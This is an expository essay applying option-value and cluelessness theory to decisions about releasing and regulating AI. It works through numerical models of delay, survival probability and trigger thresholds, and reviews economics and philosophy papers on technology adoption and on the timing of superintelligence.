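# Expiring Options and the Cost of Waiting in Competitive AI Development

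## Waiting to learn when long-run effects are unknown

An option to wait is the ability to put off a decision that is hard to undo and make it later with more information. Its option value is the extra worth of keeping the choice open, compared with deciding at once. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about forests and other natural assets, and later applied it to business investment. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because companies, governments and research funders all face decisions about AI whose consequences they understand poorly. Companies and countries also compete in AI, and the technology moves quickly, so an option can expire, meaning that its holder loses it before using it because a rival acted first, a chance to make rules passed, or time ran out.

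Suppose a government is considering a law that would require companies to get a licence before releasing any AI system above a set level of capability. Supporters say a licensing office could stop a dangerous release and would build expertise the state lacks. Opponents say compliance costs would shut out small firms, leave the market to a few large ones, and push some development into countries with weaker oversight. Officials can make fair guesses about the first few years, such as staffing, fees and product delays. They can say much less about who will control the technology in thirty years, with or without the law, and how that will turn out. A cautious minister might well suggest waiting a few years to see what happens.

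### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the ministers' predicament cluelessness, which means having no good basis for judging whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form from a troubling one.

The harmless form applies to almost everything anyone does. If I help an old lady across the road, I delay a few strangers by some seconds, which changes who meets whom, which children they conceive, and everything those children go on to do. Greaves denies that such effects fade over time, since the number of altered lives grows with each generation. She also denies that they cancel out. If each effect is a step of fixed size in a random direction, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. So nobody can know which act will turn out better. This hardly matters for a decision,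 though, because any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which leaving her at the kerb does. Together, the two stories add nothing to the difference in expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Greaves calls the troubling form "complex cluelessness." In her account, it arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and people who have studied the matter disagree about whether the world has too many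 people or too few. The appeal to counterpart stories fails here because the arguments that the world is overpopulated don't mirror the arguments that it is underpopulated.

She adds that any large policy decision has this structure, and gives wars and taxes for education or healthcare as examples. The licensing law has it too. The possibility that passing the law sets off a hurricane belongs to the harmless form, so ministers can ignore it. But the worries about concentrated markets and dangerous releases are specific and point in opposite directions, and there is no common scale for weighing them against each other.

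Greaves is tentative about how deep the problem goes. People choose jobs and decide whether to have children under the same three conditions, and most are quite comfortable having to use judgement. Perhaps governments should be too, though the replies to cluelessness need their own argument.

### Imprecise probabilities and a permissive rule

The orthodox advice to the ministers is to assign a probability to each possible outcome and choose the act with the highest expected value. On this view, a minister who finds the evidence confusing must still settle on a number, and doing so resolves the problem. Greaves takes seriously the possibility that this is right, but she also explores an alternative, imprecise probabilities, in which the minister holds a range of probabilities when the evidence does not single one out. For the licensing law, the range might run from "probably harmful over the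 long run" to "probably beneficial". Cluelessness can then be described fairly exactly as a situation in which the act with the highest expected value depends on which probability in the range is used.

A range cannot be plugged into the ordinary rule of maximising expected value, so it needs a decision rule of its own. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, examines one that decision theorists call the maximality rule. Write R for the set of probability functions that make up the range. Then an agent should prefer act A to act B just in case

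EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in R,

where EV_p is expected value calculated with the probabilities p. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on every member of R. It follows that an act is required only if it does better than each alternative on every probability in the range. One dissenting probability is enough to remove the requirement.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 a wish. The other distributes bednets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved a young life for roughly $4,500. On direct effects alone, the bednets are clearly better. Once the donor counts effects on population, economic growth and the risk of human extinction, Mogensen thinks that a reasonable range of probabilities will include some on which the wishes are the better choice. An impartial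 donor who follows the rule then need not prefer either charity. He expects much the same of projects aimed directly at the far future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, because nobody has good evidence that they achieve their aims.

Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that a rational agent's range of probabilities must be so wide, and that he relies largely on intuition here. He claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. The philosopher Adam Elga identified a flaw in the rule using two bets offered in quick succession. The first pays $15 if some proposition is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, yet with a wide enough range the rule permits declining both in turn. This matters for waiting because governments usually postpone a law repeatedly, session by session, and each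 postponement may be defensible even when the series is a mistake.

The rival rules also have problems. Under one, the agent judges each act by its worst expected value in the range, which Mogensen finds far too pessimistic for reason to require. Greaves considers the maximality rule, which she calls the "liberal criterion", alongside a restrictive criterion that permits an act only if no alternative beats it on any probability. In a case of cluelessness, the restrictive criterion forbids every act. She leans towards a third view, that it is indeterminate which acts are permissible, because she thinks it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. None of these rules settles whether the ministers should pass the law today or reject it for good.

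### Where option value comes from

So far the ministers have had two choices. Waiting is a third, and the economics of irreversible decisions explains why it may be the best.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy will generally place some restriction on activities whose environmental costs are uncertain and permanent. Claude Henry reached the same idea that year. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis explains the reasoning in its chapter *Quasi-option value*, using the example of a forest that a planner can either keep or clear for farming.

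A planner has two periods in which to decide whether to clear a forest for crops. She knows what the crops would yield but not what the standing forest is worth, because its plants may hold valuable genetic information. She will find out by the second period. Clearing the forest is permanent. An ordinary cost-benefit study compares clearing now with preserving forever and picks the one with the higher expected value. But the planner can also wait one period, learn the forest's value, and clear it only if it does not prove valuable. By waiting, she gives up one period's crops. Clearing now is therefore justified only if it beats waiting, which is a stricter test than beating permanent preservation. The chapter defines the value of waiting as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of clearing now and preserving forever.

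Waiting brings a gain only if the outcome is uncertain, the planner cannot undo the commitment, and information arrives in the meantime. A planner who could restore the forest would have no reason to hold back, and one who would never learn more would, as the OECD chapter puts it, have nothing to gain by delay. The reasoning holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to firms deciding whether to build a factory or launch a product. A firm that invests gives up the chance to invest later with better, though never complete, information, and should count that loss as a cost of the project. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the environmental concept, quasi-option value, from the one in the investment literature. The two are defined differently, but both depend on uncertainty and irreversibility.

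Few studies estimate the value of waiting to learn, and their results disagree. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which this value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that giving up a further year of learning reduced what people would pay by more than 75%. Wesseler found a positive value in postponing genetically modified crops in Europe, which is perhaps the closest of these cases to a decision about a new technology. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* confirms that the theoretical case for holding back applies widely, but shows that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

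### Why waiting looks like an answer to cluelessness

The ministers seem to meet the conditions. They are uncertain, a licensing regime is hard to dismantle once firms and officials have built their work around it, and the next few years should bring evidence. The OECD chapter also allows for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, since waiting may reveal something about them. If the ministers start with a range of probabilities, waiting could narrow it until every probability in it favors the same choice.

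Waiting also has an advantage over rejecting the law for good. During the wait the country has no licensing law, just as it would after a rejection, and the government can still reject the law at the end. If waiting does no harm in itself and the government makes good use of what it learns, waiting does at least as well as rejection on every probability in the range, and strictly better on any that leaves a chance of evidence in the law's favour. So a rule that could not choose between passing and rejecting the law may still choose between waiting and rejecting it.

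The comparison with passing the law now is less clear. If the probability that the law is beneficial is close to 1, delay mostly loses the law's early benefits. Waiting is better than passing the law now on every probability in the range only if learning is worth more than those benefits even at the optimistic end. Otherwise the maximality rule permits both options.

Two further doubts apply even when waiting does little harm. First, information is harder to use well with a range of probabilities than with a single number, because a government that is still torn after the wait may make a choice that looks poor on some of the probabilities it held at the start. Mogensen reports a result of Bradley and Steele that the maximality rule sometimes permits an agent to refuse free information. Second, a few years could show whether firms move abroad or whether a licensing office can hire competent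 staff, but they will not show the effects over centuries that made the ministers clueless.

### The assumption that the option lasts

In the forest example, the planner can wait one period and still find the forest standing because the model assumes that nobody else can clear it. Everything she gains from learning depends on this assumption, since the information is useless to her if someone clears the land while she waits. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, economists writing on investment under uncertainty, count flexibility in timing among the theory's premises. The argument that cluelessness is a reason to wait usually relies on this premise without stating it.

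The objection, then, is that "wait and see" assumes the ministers will be able to act later. They have only a chance of being able to, and the smaller that chance, the lower the value of waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post from a forum on effective philanthropy, says that delay often reduces the total benefits gradually and sometimes misses a key window. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which helps with the licensing law. A government can amend or repeal a statute with some difficulty, and the easier repeal is, the weaker the reason to wait.

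Inaction can have irreversible effects too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. A government may be stuck with a bad licensing law once it passes one, but if it waits, companies may release systems that no later law can recall. Either choice can close off options, so it is misleading to describe only one of them as "keeping options open".

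How an option expires depends on who holds it. Three kinds of holder face the problem in AI.

| Holder | What it could put off | What could take the choice away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Releasing a new system | A rival releases a similar system first |
| Government | Passing a law such as the licensing scheme | Political support fades, or the industry becomes too costly to change |
| Funder or researcher | Spending money or effort on a problem | Powerful AI arrives before the research is complete |

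Expiry affects each of them differently. A developer whose rival moves first still has a product to sell, though it may have lost the advantage of being early. A government that misses its moment can perhaps legislate later, with more difficulty and less effect. The funder keeps her money but loses the use she was saving it for, because research that takes ten years is of little help if the systems it concerns arrive in five.

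The three parties' options are also linked. The funder's deadline depends on how fast developers work, and the government's depends on what developers have already released. A developer that stops waiting may therefore end the government's wait too, since a licensing office cannot hold back a system that the public already has.

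## How the chance of losing an option changes the value of waiting

Suppose a developer has finished a powerful AI system and is deciding whether to publish it in a form that anyone can copy, which cannot be undone. The developer judges the outcome by its effect on everyone, not by its own profit. It thinks publication has a 60% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 80. Publishing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average, so the developer would publish if it had to choose between now and never.

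It could also wait for a safety study that will show which case holds. If the study finds harm, the developer keeps the system private and scores 0. If it finds none, the developer publishes and gains 100. If the choice were certain to remain open, waiting would be worth 60, or 32 more than publishing now. The 32 is the average harm the developer avoids by waiting, 40% of 80.

### The break-even chance of survival

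The choice may not remain open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* is a recent model of firms adopting AI, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) repeats a warning from the management literature that a postponed decision counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later. The survival probability s, the chance that the option still exists when the wait ends, puts a number on that right. The residual value R is what the outcome is worth on average if the option disappears. Write G for the gain, B for the loss and p for the probability of the gain. Then

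acting now = pG − (1 − p)B

waiting = s·pG + (1 − s)R

Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the break-even survival probability:

s* = (pG − (1 − p)B − R) / (pG − R)

The developer should wait if s is above s* and publish now if it is below. Put another way, waiting is right when the harm it avoids, (1 − p)B, exceeds the good it puts at risk, (1 − s)(pG − R).

The answer depends heavily on R. If the need that the system would have met simply passes, losing the option leaves the world as it was, so R = 0 and s* = 28/60, or 0.47. The developer should then wait even if it has only an even chance of being able to publish later. If instead a careless rival publishes a worse system and does harm worth 40 that publishing first would have prevented, R = −40 and s* rises to 68/100, or 0.68. If the rival would publish a system just as good and just as untested, R = 28 and s* falls to zero.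 Waiting is then never worse than publishing, because its worst result is the one the developer would have got by publishing at once.

Converting a survival probability into a length of time requires the hazard rate h, the yearly rate at which the option disappears. If h is constant, the option's chance of lasting T years is e^(−hT), and the longest worthwhile wait is ln(1/s*)/h. At h = 0.25, the option has a 78% chance of lasting one year, 61% of lasting two and 47% of lasting three. The longest worthwhile wait for the study is then just over three years if R = 0, but only about a year and a half if R = −40. The rate of 0.25 is only an illustration, and halving it would double both waits.

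It is sound to discount whatever comes after the wait by the chance that the option survives, provided that the time of the loss is independent of what the holder is learning. The mathematician Ester Samuel-Cahn proved a general result of this kind. *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (2026) applies it to a financial contract that has a fixed end date but may vanish at random before then. A government is often in that position, because its term ends on a known date but it may fall sooner.

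### Learning only part of the answer

Few studies settle the matter completely. Suppose the study's verdict is right 80% of the time, whether the system is good or harmful. The probability of a favourable verdict is then 0.56, made up of 0.48 from correct verdicts on a good system and 0.08 from mistaken verdicts on a harmful one. Publishing only after a favourable verdict brings 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 80 = 41.6 on average. After an unfavourable verdict the developer should hold back, since publishing then would lower that average by 13.6.

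The wait is therefore worth at most 41.6, compared with 60 for a perfect study, and the break-even survival probability for R = 0 rises from 0.47 to 28/41.6, or 0.67. At a hazard rate of 0.25, the longest worthwhile wait falls from three years to about 19 months. A study that is right less than about 65% of the time is useless to this developer, because publishing would still look better than holding back even after an unfavourable result. When R = 0, waiting for such a study gains nothing at any survival probability.

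Better evidence usually takes longer, so the developer may have to choose between a rough answer soon and a good one later. If the 80% study takes one year, waiting for it is worth 0.78 × 41.6, or about 32. If the perfect study takes three years, waiting for it is worth about 28, hardly more than publishing today. The rough study is the better choice, though it will sometimes mislead.

Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, study a continuous version of this trade-off. An observer watches a noisy signal of whether a reward is positive or negative, and can take the reward at any moment until it vanishes at a random time. One of their examples is a company interviewing a job applicant who may accept another offer. They prove that the company should hire the applicant as soon as its estimate of her ability crosses a boundary that shifts with time. They also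 show that turning her down before the end has no benefit, since the company can reject her by doing nothing. The same reasoning favoured waiting over rejecting the licensing law for good.

Their model also allows the time of the loss to depend on the quality of the reward. Strong candidates tend to find other jobs sooner than weak ones. Something similar could happen with publishing an AI system, since others will be quick to supply an application that really is valuable. Suppose the developer's option has a 40% chance of surviving the wait if publication would do good, and a 90% chance if it would do harm. The average survival probability is 0.6, which is above the break-even of 0.47. But with R = 0, survival matters only when the developer would want to use the option, so the wait is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24, less than the 28 from publishing now. The fact that nobody else has taken the opportunity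 also becomes evidence that publication would do harm. If the option is still there at the end of this wait, and the study has been abandoned, the chance that publication does good has fallen from 60% to 40%, and publishing now loses 8 on average.

### A trigger for acting

In many decisions, the estimated value of acting drifts up and down from month to month, rather than changing on a single date when a study's results arrive. The holder has to decide how high the value must go before acting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out this threshold for an irreversible project, and the same rule appears in the later work of Dixit and Pindyck. One of their examples is a government considering building a canal through the Everglades.

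Let I be the fixed cost of acting, and V the present value of the benefits if the holder acts today. V changes by random percentages with yearly volatility (standard deviation) σ. Let r be the interest rate, and δ the yearly return, as a share of V, that the holder gives up by waiting. V then grows on average at the rate r − δ.

Suppose the holder resolves to act the first time V reaches some level C. The payoff on that day will be C − I. Since the day is uncertain and may be far off, the holder must discount the payoff, and the average discount turns out to be (V/C)^β for a number β greater than 1. Raising C makes the payoff larger but also later and less likely. The best compromise is the C that maximises (C − I)(V/C)^β, which is

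V* = β/(β − 1) × I

So the holder should act when V reaches V*, which is always more than the cost. The number β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − (r + h) = 0

The hazard rate h appears only in the last term, next to the interest rate. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of the benefits dropping to zero has exactly the same effect as a higher interest rate. A payment t years away is multiplied by e^(−rt) because it is late and by e^(−ht) because the option may be gone by then. If the expected growth of V is the same, a holder with a 5% interest rate and a 25% hazard rate should be as impatient as one with a 30% interest rate and no hazard.

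Take r = δ = 5%, so that V has no tendency to rise or fall, and σ = 30%. For comparison, McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 20%. The trigger then falls as the hazard rises:

| Hazard rate h | Chance of lasting one year | Act when V reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.50 × I |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.93 × I |
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.72 × I |
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.47 × I |
| 0.50 | 61% | 1.33 × I |
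| 1.00 | 37% | 1.23 × I |

A 5% yearly chance of losing the option removes more than a third of the premium over cost that the holder would otherwise demand. Further increases in that chance have less effect, and a holder who expects to lose the option within about a year should still want benefits 23% above the cost.

Higher volatility has the opposite effect. It makes waiting more valuable because the holder gains from large favourable surprises in V and can ignore large unfavourable ones by not acting. If σ doubles to 60%, the trigger at h = 0.25 rises from 1.47 to about 2.1 times the cost. AI is a fast-moving field that might have both a high hazard and a high volatility, so the speed of change does not by itself show whether a developer or a government should act sooner.

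The model assumes that the option's holder knows the current value of V exactly and is unsure only of its future value, whereas ministers considering a licensing law do not know what the law would be worth today. It also takes h as given. The survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) notes that this kind of model does not explain why competitors enter when they do, and that explaining this requires a theory of how rivals respond to each other.

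### Why a risk of losing the option does not rescue a bad act

The trigger never falls below I, however large h becomes. As h grows without limit, so does β, and β/(β − 1) falls toward 1. The chance of losing the option can reduce the premium for waiting almost to zero, but acting is still a mistake when the benefits are less than the costs. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report a similar result from Lambrecht and Perraudin, who studied a firm that doesn't know its rival's costs. The firm's trigger lies between its own cost and the trigger it would use if it had no rival.

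The developer's decision has the same property when R = 0. Suppose the chance that publication does good is 40% instead of 60%. Publishing now then loses 8 on average, while waiting is worth 40s, which is never negative. A developer who is told the opportunity will be gone by next month has a reason to decide this month, but the right decision is still not to publish.

The conclusion changes if losing the option does harm. With R = −40, waiting is worth 40s − 40(1 − s) = 80s − 40, which is worse than −8 whenever s is below 0.4. Publishing a system that is more likely to do harm than good can then be the least bad choice. Arguments of the form "if we don't, someone worse will" rely on a negative R.

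They also assume that acting first prevents the rival's harm. If the careless rival publishes its system whatever the developer does, the 40 counts equally against acting and waiting, so it drops out of the comparison. The break-even then returns to 0.47 in the original example, and publishing is again a mistake in the 40% example. If acting would avert only part of the harm, only that part belongs in R.

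A higher hazard rate is a reason to act sooner only if acting sooner protects the holder from the hazard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose advancing technology raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If such a disaster would destroy the benefits of publication whether or not the developer had already published, and most of those benefits lie in the future, then publishing now is worth about 28s and waiting is worth 60s, so waiting is better at every value of s.

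### Deadlines, hazards and shrinking prizes

So far we have assumed that the option disappears at a constant rate, but options can expire in other ways. The table compares four of them for the original developer, assuming R = 0 and a perfect study whose results arrive at the end of the wait.

| How the option expires | Chance of surviving T years | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline in year D | Certain before D, zero after | Any wait that ends before D |
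| Constant hazard of 0.25 | e^(−0.25T) | 3.0 years |
| Hazard rising from zero by 0.1 each year | e^(−0.05T²) | 3.9 years |
| Gain shrinking at a rate of 0.25 a year | Certain, but the gain falls to 100e^(−0.25T) | 3.0 years |

A known deadline causes the least trouble, because the holder can wait until the day before and then act on whatever evidence has arrived. If the study finishes in time, the developer gets 60, and if it is late, the developer can still publish without it and get 28. So if delay does no other harm, there is no reason to act early. McDonald and Siegel point out that on the final day the trigger falls to the cost of investing, since there is no later date to wait for. They could not find a formula for the trigger before the deadline, so it generally has to be calculated numerically.

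The oil and gas industry offers good evidence on how firms behave under a known deadline. A typical American lease gives a firm three to ten years to drill a productive well. If it succeeds, it keeps the lease for as long as the well produces, and if it doesn't, it loses the lease. In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024) studied leases in the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana, and found that drilling was heavily concentrated in the last few months before leases ran out, much as the theory predicts.

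They also found that many leases had only a single well, drilled just before the deadline, and their model implies that some of these wells had negative expected profits. The average Haynesville well cost about $10 million. Firms were willing to lose money on one well because it secured the right to drill others on the same land indefinitely. The profit figures come from an estimated model, not company accounts, but the explanation fits the pattern of drilling. The rule about losing acts still holds if the value of an act includes any later options it preserves. A government that passes a minimal licensing law mainly to have an office it can expand later is making a similar calculation.

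Acting just before a deadline can sometimes be worthwhile. In Herrnstadt and colleagues' simulations, a deadline alone reduced the total value of a lease to the landowner and the firm. But when the firm also had to pay the landowner a quarter of its revenue, it waited too long to drill. The deadline countered that delay and recovered about 7% of the value lost because of the payment.

Under a constant hazard, unlike a deadline, the risk of losing the option is the same every year, so the holder gets no warning that the end is near. This makes repeated postponement tempting. At h = 0.25, waiting one year for a perfect study is worth 0.78 × 60, or about 47, compared with 28 from publishing now. If the study then slips by a year, the same calculation gives the same answer, and it will do so after every further delay. Each postponement is reasonable on its own, but the developer is wrong to believe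 each year that the study is only a year away. After ten postponements, the chance that the developer still has a choice to make is about 8%.

The holder may also be unsure of the rate. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, which averages 0.25. The chance of surviving three years is then 56%, compared with 47% when the rate is known to be 0.25, and the longest worthwhile wait increases from three years to about four and a half, mainly because the rate might be 0.05. If the option does last four and a half years, the holder should be about 86% confident that the rate is 0.05. Holders therefore have reason to lower their estimate of h the longer the option survives, although it may survive because nobody else wants it, which could mean it is worth less.

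When the hazard rises over time, waiting carries little risk at first and a large risk later. *Multiple Stopping Options on a Geometric Random Walk* (2026) builds this into a model of a financial option with an unknown end date by assuming that the chance of surviving the next step never improves. In the table's example, the option has a 95% chance of lasting the first year, but if it reaches the end of the fourth, it has only a 64% chance of lasting the fifth. A holder in this position should do its learning at the start. This may be the closest description of many decisions about AI, if rivals become more able to act in the holder's place as the technology advances.

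When the prize shrinks over time, the option remains but loses value with delay. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe how early models of competition used both gradual and sudden losses. Competitor entry that a firm can foresee works like a steady cost of waiting, while random entry works like a sudden drop in value. Both lead the firm to act earlier.

A hazard of losing the option and a shrinking gain are not interchangeable, however. They give the same three-year limit in the developer's example only because the study is perfect, so the developer never acts on a wrong verdict. With the 80% study, a two-year wait is worth about 25 under a hazard of 0.25 and about 23 if the gain shrinks at the same rate. Shrinkage gives the lower value because it cuts the gain from a right verdict to 61 but leaves the harm from a wrong one at 80. The gap is larger in the trigger model, where a value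 that shrinks at 25% a year lowers the trigger to 1.17 times the cost, against 1.47 for a 25% hazard. Under a hazard, the holder risks losing V − I, since a holder who never acts never pays I. Shrinkage takes a quarter of V each year and leaves the cost unchanged.

So the holder needs to know how its option expires as well as how fast. A funder whose research must be complete before a fixed date can spend most of the time learning, as long as it leaves enough time for the work. If the date is unknown, it has to start before it has a complete answer. If the research only becomes somewhat less useful each year, starting late still brings some benefit, but because that benefit is smaller, the funder should want more confidence before paying the full cost.

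## What delay teaches and what it costs when there is no rival

A case without rivals makes it easier to see what competition changes. Suppose a single authority controls a powerful AI system that nobody else can release. The authority's yearly chance of losing the choice to a rival is zero, so it can wait as long as it likes. Waiting may still be a mistake, because people go without the system's benefits in the meantime and the authority may learn less than it hopes.

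### Learning about irreversible damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society deciding how fast to adopt a new technology, such as generative AI, across many sectors of the economy. The technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster strikes at some random time. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, while others are stuck with the new one and the damage it does. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that the technology is safe.

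Using the technology in a sector for one more year brings extra output. It also brings a small chance that the disaster strikes that year and leaves the sector stuck. A planner who cares about everyone should use the technology only where the extra output is worth that chance, which means only where the damage would be below some limit L. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman give the limit as

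L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)]

Here α is how well the new technology does the sector's work, and e^(−q) is the old technology's productivity as a share of the new one's, so α − e^(−q) is the yearly gain from switching. The yearly chance of getting stuck is μλη, where μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The last term is the value of the old technology, which a stuck sector gives up.

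Suppose α = 1 and a new technology is 25% more productive than the old one, with productivity growing at 3% a year compared with 1% for the old one. The discount rate is 5%. There is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, a disaster rate of 10% a year if it is, and an even chance of getting stuck. At the start, the planner should admit only sectors where the damage would be less than about 0.8 times the technology's output. If no disaster occurs in the first ten years, the probability of danger falls from 50% to 27% and the limit rises to 1.2. If there is still no disaster, the limit reaches 2.3 after twenty years and 5.5 after thirty. More generally, Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later.

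The advice depends on the damage being irreversible. If every sector could go back, η would be zero and L infinite, so the planner would use the technology wherever it was more productive. The advice also depends on how damage grows. When damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a sector that cannot go back loses more every year. In the example, if the technology's growth rises from 3% to 4%, a sector whose damage would be twice its output should wait about 21 years instead of 18.

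Unregulated firms adopt the technology inefficiently because they do not bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but usually does not make adoption efficient. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two economists tentatively favour slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and extra restrictions in particular sectors.

### Harms that appear only in use

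In the formula, μ falls as years pass without a disaster, at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. That is reasonable if laboratory research can uncover the danger, but much less reasonable for harms that nobody notices until many people use the product.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) accepts that Acemoglu and Lensman have found a precautionary motive for delay, but argues that it depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner, so regulators can respond. The case for moving faster is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

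The developer from the previous section has a 60% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 80. If it can find out which only by letting people use the system, waiting teaches it nothing, and publishing to everyone is still worth 28. It could instead run the system on its own computers, offer it to 5% of users, and shut it off if things go badly. Ignoring the time it takes, this trial is worth 58.4, almost as much as a perfect study. The trial makes sense even when the chance of good is only 40%, because it would be worth 37.6, while publishing to everyone would lose 8 on average.

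This assumes that a small trial does only a little harm. If a thief could copy the system during the trial, or a single user could cause the whole disaster, the trial would be no better than full publication. A trial suits a chatbot that invents court cases, because the mistakes embarrass some lawyers and its maker can correct it. Trial use is a poor way to learn about a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, and developers can test for that ability before release.

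A regulator may not know which of these situations it is in. Laboratories are best placed to find out, but in *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out that laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best under the least favourable way in which learning could unfold, and find that it is a simple combination of a fixed tax on risky research and development and a hard quota on experimentation. The quota lets society learn by use while limiting how much it can lose. They compare this rule with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under limits set by a regulator.

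### Counting the deaths during a delay

Neither side of this argument says much about what people lose while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes that loss central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers when to launch an AI that far exceeds human abilities, given that it might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting stance). About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

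Bostrom's first model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

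The second model lets the authority wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), x₀ the risk of launching today, and k the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Expected remaining life, if launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − x₀e^(−kt))/m₁

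The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Finding the best t gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

x* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, x* is 19%. At that level of risk, another year of work would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2.5% of people would die during the year, and most of them would have survived a launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year, waiting does more good and x* falls to about 3%, while at 1% a year x* is 69%.

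Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the best delay from today for some of his settings. The third column uses the model just described. The fourth discounts future years of life at 3% a year, the fifth also assumes life is twice as good after a successful launch, and the last also assumes people value an extra year less when they already expect many.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly cut in risk | Basic model | 3% discounting | Better life afterwards | Diminishing value of years |
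|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. Otherwise the best delay is usually a few years at most. The upper rows mostly support him, but the last two show how much the best delay depends on inputs nobody knows. With slow progress and an even chance of disaster, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, because discounting shrinks the gain from a successful launch. Undiscounted, 1,400 years is 35 times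 as much as 40, but at 3% a year the two are worth about 33 and 18 years. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year but doesn't estimate the true one.

The best delay also depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give an x* of about 6% at 10% yearly progress, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would be nearly eleven years instead of eight months. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch.

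One reader who reprogrammed the basic model reported a small error in its table of delays. It is probably in the entry for a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress, which is printed as 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk. Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years. The error doesn't change his general conclusion.

### Reaching capability quickly and pausing before release

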